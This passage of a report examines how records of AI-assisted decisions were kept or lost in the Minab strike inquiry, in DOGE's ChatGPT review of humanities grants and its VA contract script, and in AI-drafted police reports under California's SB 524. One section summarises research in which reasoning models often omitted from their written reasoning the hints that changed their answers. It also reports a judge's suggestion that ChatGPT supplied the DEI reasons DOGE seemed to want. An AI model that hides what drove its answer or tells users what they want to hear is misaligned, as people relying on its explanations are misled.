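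Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti they blamed human analysts, who they said had built the target list, failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since software could have examined the images more closely or searched the internet. His article appeared on 18 March, before most details of the inquiry had reached the press.

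Officials directly involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that the intelligence was indeed outdated, but that some Centcom personnel had also relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, and that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

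These accounts are largely compatible. People produced the false premise, and at least one person had evidence against it by 2019. If the officials in the inquiry are right, the software contributed because staff assumed it made a check that it did not make. Palantir's software could have worked as designed even if Centcom relied on it too much.

The reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Analysts had put the site in the database years earlier, and the statement that the site "emerged" as a recommended target could describe a ranking by software, a filter that a planner set, or a person's choice from a long list. Only Maven's records and the planners' records could show which. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures don't help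 much either, because the known error at Minab was in a database entry that people had made.

The two accounts of the warnings are harder to reconcile. According to CNN, commanders bypassed warnings about old data. Bloomberg's sources described staff who waited for Maven to flag old data, which suggests they saw no warning. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in the target-development system but not in Maven, or if commanders saw them and other staff did not. If Maven failed to display the warnings, the Pentagon could fix that with a technical change, but if commanders read them and proceeded anyway, adding more warnings might not help much.

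Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, but the Los Angeles Times gives no figures. To catch the Minab error, the function would have needed recent images, public information about the school, or access to the separate tool that held the analyst's remark.

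### Two dates for every fact

Many databases store only the current value of each entry. Suppose an employee moves house on 1 March but doesn't tell the payroll office until 20 March. If a clerk then overwrites the old address, nobody can later tell from the database which address the office had on 10 March, or why a letter sent that day went to the wrong house.

Two-date record-keeping solves this problem by storing both when a fact was true and when the database contained it. Database designers call these *valid time* and *transaction time*, and a database that stores both is *bitemporal*. On 20 March the clerk keeps the old row but marks it as superseded from that day. The clerk then adds two rows, one giving the old address until 1 March and one giving the new address from then on.

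A colleague can now ask where the employee lived on 10 March and which address the payroll database contained that day. The employee lived at the new address, but the database contained the old one. The second answer is the as-of state, meaning what a database contained at a given moment, which can be recovered even after later changes.

The published accounts allow a rough reconstruction for the Minab building.

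| Statement about the building | When it held in the world | When the target database contained it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a Revolutionary Guard facility | Until some time between 2013 and 2016 | For years before the strike, and still on 28 February 2026 | Images about seven years old |
| It is a school, separate from the base | From 2017 at the latest | Not before the strike | Commercial images, the school's website, and probably the analyst's 2019 remark in another tool |

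An investigator would first ask what the target database contained for this site on 27 February 2026. The answer is "Revolutionary Guard facility". If somebody has since overwritten the entry to correct it, a search today would return "school", and the investigator could not see what the planners saw.

The as-of query would not have helped the planners, because it would have returned the false classification with no sign that it was wrong. The classification had no end date in the database, which can mean either that a statement is still true or that nobody has checked it.

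This query would have exposed the problem: "List every site on the first-day target list whose newest supporting image is more than one year old, oldest first." Targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years, according to New York Times reporting cited by Bloomberg. On 27 February 2026, the query would therefore have returned the Minab site, with an image from about 2019. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but seven years would exceed almost any limit a planner might choose.

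The query should use the date of the image, not the date of the last review. US personnel reviewed the building several times after 2019. If they had ticked a box marked "reviewed" each time, and the database had counted from the last tick, the entry might have looked recent. But an analyst who opens a 2019 image in 2025 learns only what the site looked like in 2019. A confirmation must therefore record both the day the satellite took the picture and the day the analyst assessed it.

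If the seven-year figure means the images date from about 2019, they are later than the 2018 image that shows a football pitch and play markings. The targeting officials may therefore have had pictures of a school, depending on how sharp the images were. In that case, the classification was even older than the images, and nobody had properly compared the two. This would fit CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. It would also mean that the images attached to the false premise did not support it.

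The query would also have returned many other sites, and commanders who had bypassed one set of warnings might have ignored another. Staff could have made the list more useful by starting with fixed buildings that an analyst had commented on in any system, or that a public map labelled as a school or clinic. The Los Angeles Times suggests that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Checking a few dozen buildings this way would take far less time than the year-long effort on North Korea.

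### Contrary evidence and the checks people relied on

Besides dates, the target entry needed a copy of the analyst's remark, or at least a reference to it under the same site number in both systems. It also needed a note of what happened next. Somebody might have read the remark and rejected it for a good reason, or nobody might have read it, and an investigator can't tell which happened if the entry contains only the final classification.

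A record should also list the systems that staff searched. If a planner had searched only MIDB and written "No contrary evidence found," the entry would have been accurate but badly misleading. If the entry had instead read "No contrary remarks in MIDB; imagery tools not searched," the approving officer would have known that one obvious source was still unchecked.

The people in the chain also had to record which checks they were relying on. In an invented example, a planner writes "age of images checked by Maven", but Maven's record shows no such check. Anyone comparing the two would see that nobody had checked the images' age. In the Minab case, some staff expected Maven to do this check, but that became public only through interviews after the strike. If they had written it down beforehand, a supervisor or Palantir's staff at Centcom could have corrected them.

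For each site that a commander approved despite a warning, the record should give the commander's name, the time, the text of the warning and the reason for going ahead. The reason should be specific enough for an investigator to test, such as "no new image available before the deadline" rather than "expediency". An investigator could also tell from the record whether the commander read the warning about Minab or approved a large batch of sites together.

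### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had breached its duty to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day. Its 18-page report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

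Human Rights Watch had reached a similar view in March. Its *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The White House rejected the UN report. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, its spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Her reply did not address what anyone had done to verify the target. A duty to verify concerns what attackers do before a strike, so the Pentagon's records of its checks are the most direct evidence for either side.

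The military has been slow to review the strike. Within a week, officials completed the first two stages of a standard battle damage assessment, which showed that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry replaced it, but one of CNN's sources said that both could have run at the same time. Centcom also let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the inquiry. According to CNN's sources, commanders still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

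The general in charge of the inquiry submitted a report in April, and Centcom kept it for further review. In July President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. But one of CNN's sources said US military officials had known within days how the mistake happened.

In mid-October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and a Senate draft also seeks its release. The House wording may let the Pentagon put off the deadline by not declaring the inquiry complete. The Pentagon still described the inquiry as "ongoing", although officials told Bloomberg that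 it had been all but complete for months.

The elections took place on 3 November, and the report had still not appeared on 22 November. That day Sputnik reported that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike. To find out what the planners could see, judges would need the target entry as it stood on 28 February, the warnings, and the record of who approved the site, all of which the Pentagon holds.

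## Grants and contracts cancelled on a language model's advice

The Pentagon holds most of the records that could explain the Minab strike, but in two American cases from 2025, the prompts officials gave a language model and much of its output are public. In both cases, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025, used a model to pick out spending for possible cancellation. One case involved grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and teaching. The other involved contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces.

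### What ChatGPT received and returned

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and the lawsuits revealed the spreadsheets behind the cancellations. One plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), has listed 39 exhibits online, including the prompts, ChatGPT's answers and sworn interviews with the officials involved.

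Executive orders had directed agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects. NEH staff began the selection by rating every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium or low on these subjects, or as "N/A" if they saw no connection. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, received the ratings in March. According to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), Fox then gave ChatGPT the descriptions of the 1,162 grants rated N/A.

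His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer "factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. In the last sentence, he told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), quotes the prompt without that sentence. The omission did not affect her decision, but anyone who wants to test ChatGPT's answers needs the whole prompt.

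ChatGPT received only the short project description from the NEH's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh had not read the grant applications or the expert reviews, and did not supply them. Fox also did not define DEI in the prompt, so a "Yes" might reflect a different definition from his own. He testified that he counted as DEI any grant about a particular minority group, whether defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion.

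The surviving text makes it possible to apply the "according to" test from the first section, with the grant description as the source.

| Project, according to its description | ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" | Result of checking the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | It provides insight into "Jewish thought" | The description supports this fact. Whether the fact makes the project DEI depends on a definition that Fox did not supply. |
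| Digitising anatomical flap books so that readers can still use the flaps | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" | The passage that McMahon quotes from the description mentions interactivity but not inclusivity. |
| A history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced city officials, followed by the tag "#DEI" | The description supports this fact, but nothing in the reason connects it to DEI. |

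The plastics answer also breaks two of the prompt's instructions, because it runs to nearly 180 characters and contains the words "this description". ChatGPT may have failed to follow them. But the court filings quote ChatGPT's reasons from three different columns of the same sheet, so Fox may have run more than one version of the prompt. If he did, a checker would need to know which version produced each answer.

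### From a "Yes" to a cancelled grant

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH's ratings in a new spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. He included every grant that NEH staff had rated as a risk, even a low one. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either a note that the NEH had identified the DEI connection or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word.

This spreadsheet went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue for projects whose stated rationale made clear that they had no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Questioned under oath about individual entries, McDonald agreed that several of the reasons did not make sense and said that the one for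 the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

Grants were usually cancelled even when ChatGPT answered "No". The plaintiffs' statement describes about 400 further grants that neither the NEH nor ChatGPT had flagged. DOGE presumed these were wasteful and marked them for cancellation unless they fitted the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Even if all 40 came from this group, DOGE cancelled roughly nine in ten of the unflagged grants. ChatGPT supplied reasons for many of the cancellations, but DOGE would probably have cancelled most of those grants even if ChatGPT had answered differently.

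The grant holders were given yet another set of reasons. One version of the cancellation letter, dated 1 April, cites a change in funding priorities and an executive order about reducing the bureaucracy, and does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It also states that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply" with the terms of the grant agreement. This is a factual claim about each recipient, but the same sentence went to grant holders whatever they had done, and McMahon found that DOGE had made no such findings about individual recipients.

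On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's legal powers. The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's directives and reducing discretionary spending, and that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. According to the passage quoted by SDNY Blog, a site that follows the court, the government said that Fox used the tool only to bring out context and "inform DEI rationale". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that its use was no excuse.

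The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before the government had produced the documents on DOGE's role, McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE exceeded its powers. Once the emails and spreadsheets were in evidence, she decided the same claim in their favour without a trial.

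### The first 10,000 characters of a contract

The VA review became public through reporting by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, which published an annotated copy of the script for finding contracts the department could do without. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote the script and called such contracts "munchable".

The script used a language model twice on each contract, first to extract basic information and then to judge whether the contract was munchable. Each time, the script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of the document, roughly 2,500 words according to The Independent. Government contracts often open with forms, addresses and general terms, and describe the work further on. For a contract of 60,000 characters, the model would have received only one sixth of the text.

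The instructions for the second pass were also vague. For contracts under which the VA orders services as it needs them, the script marked recruitment and staffing as munchable but medical equipment as protected. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of ProPublica's reporting, shows that the script told the model to consider ending other services that were not "core medical/benefits". The script did not define that phrase or explain how to recognise a consultant the VA needed, so the result depended on the model's interpretation, as it did with Fox's use of "DEI".

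The errors in the contract values are easier to measure. The model put more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, according to the ProPublica text excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. Some were worth as little as $35,000. For a contract of that size, the comparison is:

- true value: $35,000
- value reported by the model: $34,000,000
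- overstatement: $33,965,000, which makes the reported value about 971 times the true one

A manager looking for savings would reasonably start with the larger contracts. The false value of $34 million would put this contract near the top of many lists, but cancelling it could save at most $35,000. The error could therefore affect which contracts people examined first, even if the munchable label was correct.

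Lavingia conceded that there had been mistakes. An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and he told ProPublica, in an article republished by Truthout, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. He used AI to help write the script and had a first version working on his second day. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, praised DOGE's work on the contracts and said that, to the department's knowledge, the review was the first of its kind.

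Experts questioned the 10,000-character limit because OpenAI's models could accept inputs more than 50 times as long. Lavingia answered that he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract, according to emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*. This may explain the limit on each request, but not why he sent only the opening of each contract. The script could have divided a 60,000-character contract into six parts and asked about each. That would have taken more time and computing, and somebody would have had to reconcile six answers, but the model would have received the passage describing the work.

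Lavingia's main defence was that he gave the list to VA employees, that they corrected errors, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". But people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, since somebody could have reviewed every contract without colleagues knowing who it was or what they had read. An investigator testing Lavingia's claim for a single contract would need the model's original answer, the corrected figure, the name of the person who changed it and the documents that person consulted. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of the tool.

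### What to save with every answer

Suppose a contract worth $35,000 is 60,000 characters long, and its price first appears at character 22,000. The second page includes the VA's annual spending on all services of this type, $34 million, and the model returns that figure as the contract's value. This contract is invented, and the real errors may have had other causes.

The model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, which did not include the price, so no model could have found it there. A reviewer who has only the full contract will find the correct price, conclude that the model misread the document, and may recommend a better model. The record must therefore contain the exact input after the script shortened it. A link to the contract is not enough, and neither is a note that the script used "the first part", because the character count can differ depending on how software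 converts the pages to plain text.

The prompt could have caused the error instead. If the prompt was for "the value of the services", the model might have taken the annual total as the answer. The same mistake would count more heavily against the model if the prompt was for "the price of this contract, or 'not stated' if the text does not give one". The reviewer needs the exact wording of the whole input, including any instructions the software added and any earlier questions in the same conversation.

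The model might also have answered "$34 thousand", and later code might have turned this into $34,000,000. The figure in the final spreadsheet would be wrong in the same way, although the model was off by only $1,000. The record must therefore include the model's raw output, saved before any other software converts it. It should also identify the model's version and settings for anyone who wants to rerun the prompt, though a rerun may give a different answer.

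A bare list of cancelled contracts would allow almost none of this. A reader could look up the true price of each contract, but would not know that anyone had believed it was $34 million. The reporters had both the script and its results, and Brandon Roberts of ProPublica told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that the results let them see where the tool had gone wrong. From the script alone, they could have found the cut-off and the undefined terms, but not the false prices.

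With the complete set of answers, the NEH plaintiffs could also look for patterns. They reported that ChatGPT never labelled a grant as DEI because it concerned white people, men, heterosexuals or another majority group. A few leaked examples could not have supported that claim, because the missing answers might have contained exceptions. Fox's earlier keyword search followed a similar pattern, including words such as "BIPOC", "tribal" and "gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual".

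The published material on the VA contracts documents the model's output better than it documents what people did with it. A "munchable" label shows what the script recommended, but the VA may have kept a contract with that label or cancelled it for reasons unrelated to the script. In the humanities case, emails and testimony connect the list to the decision.

### The reasons an agency had at the time

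Brandes borrows the rule that courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, and based the refusal on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The commission also defended its order on other grounds, including its experience of such reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider them.

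*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) applied similar reasoning to the evidence. The secretary of transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without issuing findings. When residents sued, his department submitted sworn statements written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court called them after-the-fact rationalisations and sent the case back for review on the full record that was before the secretary when he decided. If his reasons were not in that record, the court could require the officials to explain the decision.

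An agency therefore can't cancel a grant on a chatbot's answer and later defend the decision with a careful assessment written after the lawsuit began. It also can't choose which of the original documents the court sees. In the humanities case, the government first submitted 27 documents as its record, all from the NEH. None mentioned DOGE's selection criteria, the keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this was not the whole record, which must include everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

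Under this definition, model output belongs in the record if it influenced the decision. ChatGPT's explanations qualify because Fox copied them into the column of reasons. The "No" answers should qualify too, since they determined which grants went onto the DEI list and which went through a separate review. It shouldn't matter that McDonald, whose name was on the letters, had never heard of the ChatGPT prompt, because he saw what it produced and McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh actually made the decisions.

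Other courts may rule differently, because McMahon is a trial judge and her ruling does not bind them. She also did not decide the plaintiffs' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs this kind of review. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that internal deliberative documents are normally not part of the administrative record. An agency could argue that a chatbot's answer resembles a junior employee's draft memo, which officials may discuss in confidence. That argument is weaker when the answer is the only assessment anyone made of a grant, or when the agency adopts the chatbot's wording as the official reason.

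The rule also can't recover a conversation that nobody saved. McMahon could order the government to hand over Fox's spreadsheets because they still existed. If Fox had typed each description into a chat window, noted "yes" or "no" on paper and deleted the chat, the court could have questioned him about the method, but nobody could have examined the 1,162 answers.

### Why the model's own reason is weak evidence

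Fox offered ChatGPT's explanation as a reason for cancelling the grant by putting it in the "DEI Rationale" column, so a court can hold the government to it. It is much less certain whether the explanation also describes what led ChatGPT to answer "Yes".

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Fox's prompt required "Yes" or "No" first and the explanation second. Unless the model first worked through the question in hidden text, it produced the verdict before any of the explanation, so the explanation could not have led to the verdict. In describing the process, McMahon names ChatGPT but not the version, so a reader can't tell whether the model used hidden text this way.

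Models that do reason before answering can also leave out what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. Averaged over six types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would have missed the fact that best explained the answer.

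The percentages don't apply to Fox's spreadsheet, because those models date from early 2025 and exam questions with planted hints are unlike grant descriptions. But the models' explanations in the experiment could be far longer than 120 characters, and they still often omitted what had caused the answer.

McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. No explanation mentioned this influence. Her suggestion is speculation, and it depends partly on how Fox sent the grant descriptions. If he sent them all in one long chat, the earlier questions and answers were part of the input for each new grant and could have pushed the later answers towards "Yes". If he sent each one separately, only the wording of the prompt could have had that effect.

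An investigator with the stored input could test such explanations without relying on the model's self-reports. For the project on ancient writings attributed to Moses, the investigator could replace only "Jewish thought" with "ancient thought" and run both versions many times. If the share of "Yes" answers fell sharply, the phrase probably mattered. If the share stayed the same, the stated reason probably did not produce the answer, and the investigator could change the question instead, for example by asking "Is this project mainly about DEI?" rather than whether it relates to DEI "at all".

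## Police reports drafted by AI, and California's rule that the first draft be kept

The humanities plaintiffs could examine ChatGPT's answers because Fox had pasted them into a spreadsheet. Defendants have often had no comparable record of what the AI wrote when the police reports in their cases began as AI drafts. Axon, which makes Draft One, a popular report-writing program, at first chose not to store the program's drafts. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required police to keep the first draft.

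A police report is an officer's written account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and judges may use it to decide whether to hold someone before trial. Because they were not at the incident, they may take a false sentence in the report as fact.

### From a recording to a signed report

Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras, announced Draft One in April 2024 and built it on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform, according to Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports*. The Associated Press (2024) described an early use in Oklahoma City. After a sergeant and his dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour, the program drafted his report from the sounds and radio chatter his microphone had picked up.

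Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the program drafts a report. After the officer stops recording, Axon's software uploads the audio and transcribes it. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length from about 200 to 800 words. The program then suggests details that may be missing from the transcript, and the officer can type or speak them and add other notes. A language model combines all this into a narrative.

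The officer previews the draft and inserts it into an editor. Bracketed gaps mark places where the audio lacked information, and the officer must fill or remove them. Before submitting the report or copying it into another system, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. In Axon's default wording, the officer affirms that they believe the report accurately represents their "recollection of the reported events" and that they are willing to testify to it.

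Draft One uses the sound but not the video. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective, defended such reports by arguing that everything in them "was heard". *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the California bill by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, responds that these systems infer as well as transcribe. It cites a doctor's testimony about medical software that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user, which it had inferred from the patient's mention of pine needles in the yard.

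Axon offers optional settings to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as one saying that a spy network was "a group of highly trained squirrels". Another requires the officer to change a set share of the words, from 10% to 40%. Moving words around and filling bracketed gaps both count towards this share, so an officer could reach it without checking a sentence that is wrong.

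### The officer who became a frog

A story from Utah shows how background sound could get into a report, but its details are uncertain. A Heber City police sergeant told it to FOX 13, a local television station, in December 2025. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a body camera picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, so the report-writing software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated this account and credited FOX 13.

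But Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, had told the city council a very similar story in late October, before his department began its trial of Draft One. According to Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), he heard it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and the report also included a magic book that granted wishes.

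Two departments may have had similar reports, or people may have changed the details of one report as they retold it. None of the accounts includes the name of the program that wrote the sentence or the full report. The frog could also have been an error planted by Axon's absurd-error setting, rather than the result of a film, if West Jordan used Draft One with that setting on. Heber City had not switched it on. A stored first draft would help to settle whether the error was planted, because the copy that Axon's software can now keep leaves out planted errors.

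In a report about a family argument, a line of film dialogue such as "I told you I had a gun" would be much harder to spot than a mention of a frog, which any reader would notice.

### What Draft One kept before the law changed

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the department's records system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. If the department used Axon's records system, that system stored the text the officer submitted but not the first draft.

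The product's event logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but none of the text. Even finding the reports drafted with the product could be difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclosure in each report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked which reports used the program, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a records request.

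A missing first draft matters most when a sentence in the final report is shown in court to be false. In an invented case, an officer tells a man, "Your brother says you pushed him." The man says "yeah" while listening, then adds that he was in another room. The signed report reads, "He admitted pushing his brother." The defence plays the recording, and everyone in court accepts that the sentence is wrong.

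The officer says the software wrote the sentence, which is plausible because EFF had warned that a model might mistake a listener's "yeah" for a confession. But the officer could also have typed it, and the log would be the same. Having signed the report, the officer is responsible in both cases, but inventing a confession is different from overlooking a false one. As with the football match in Birmingham, the police also need to know the source of the error to decide whether to recheck other reports in which somebody said "yeah" or that officer's other reports.

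### The argument over disclosure

At a roundtable quoted by EFF, Axon's product manager for generative AI said that the company discarded the drafts "by design" because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the draft to earlier versions of a report in a word processor, which nobody expects an officer to save. On this view, the officer's account is the text the officer signs, not the provisional draft.

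Keeping drafts can add work to a prosecution, because American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that could help the accused. Somebody may have to find each draft, compare it with the final report and decide whether to hand it over. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police lobbying group, opposed the state's bill. Its president, Brian Marvel, argued that keeping every version would burden short-staffed forces and create "broad liability", according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). The California Police Chiefs Association also opposed the bill.

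EFF answered that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines the company's text with the officer's edits. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, made a due-process argument, and its director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". David Ferguson of Utah's criminal defence lawyers told the Park Record that it would be unethical for a defence lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value, so lawyers would have to check more footage. Discarding the draft may therefore move some of this work from prosecutors to the defence.

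Some prosecutors were wary too. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney suggested that police disclose each use of Draft One.

The comparison with a word processor is reasonable for the officer's successive edits but weak for the first draft, which is the only version the officer did not write. The first draft is also small, at about 800 words, compared with the footage police already store. Reading and comparing the drafts would be more of a burden than storing them, although software can highlight the differences. The time that Draft One saves might make up for that work, but the evidence is mixed. The Heber City sergeant said that AI saved him six to eight hours a week, while the only randomised trial known to the Assembly Committee on Privacy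 and Consumer Protection in July 2025 found no measurable difference in writing time.

### What California's SB 524 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, first requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy under which AI-generated reports name each AI program used, on each page or in the body of the text, and prominently state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." This disclosure does not identify which sentences the software wrote.

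California also requires the officer who prepared the report to sign it, verifying that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". This goes further than Axon's default statement, which an officer with a mistaken memory can honestly sign because it covers only whether the report matches their recollection.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, which answers part of the police's concern about liability. A defence lawyer probably could not present a difference between the draft and the report as the officer contradicting himself. The clause does not make the draft secret, but the ordinary rules on disclosure determine whether the police must give it to the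 defence.

The agency must also keep, for the same period, an audit trail that identifies the person who used AI and any video or audio used to create the report. The rule doesn't require the agency to keep those recordings, although Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, had described it as requiring "the saving of relevant audio and video". If an agency kept a report for ten years and its recordings for two, the audit trail would identify recordings that no longer existed. In some places, data-protection rules may require agencies to delete such recordings.

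Another clause bars the vendor from selling or sharing police data, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. The vendor may still use the data to fix faults and improve accuracy.

Arreguín's original proposal, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would have required police to keep every draft, and the software to record every change and who made it. Marvel said that the final version was "significantly narrowed". This matters if a supervisor also edits the report, because comparing the first and last versions can show that someone added a sentence, but not whether it was the officer or the supervisor.

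The law's definition of AI is also narrow, covering software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. It may not cover an ordinary chatbot into which an officer types notes, and it probably would not cover the Copilot search that produced the football match in Birmingham. The law sets no penalty for a missing draft and no rule for how courts should treat one.

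### Compliance in 2026, and Utah's law

When Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not meet the retention rule unless Axon changed the product or officers saved drafts themselves. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, gives December 2025 as the release date for a feature that stores the original text before the officer edits it. The feature does not save edited versions, and it is off by default, so a California department must switch it on.

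The department must also choose when to delete drafts. One setting deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the footage used for it. Axon advises agencies that keep reports longer than footage not to use this setting, and a California department that ignored the advice could break the law without noticing. Axon's records system also deletes the whole original draft if an agency partly seals an incident and redacts the narrative, so staff who need the draft must download a copy first.

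The police in Fresno, an early user of Draft One, told KVPR in October 2025 that the software already produced the required audit trail. They were still working with their vendor on storing the first draft and putting the disclosure on every page. San Diego's police do not allow officers to write reports with generative AI. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) explains that they still adopted a policy on 31 December because the law requires one from every department. These sources describe plans and rules, so they don't show how many departments now keep their drafts.

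Utah's law took effect earlier than California's but requires less. Since 7 May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a disclaimer in every police report or other law enforcement record created with generative AI. The author must also certify that they have read the record and reviewed it for accuracy. The law's scope is wider than California's, since it includes ordinary chatbots and records other than reports. But it does not require departments to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a department could lawfully discard a draft that contained errors.

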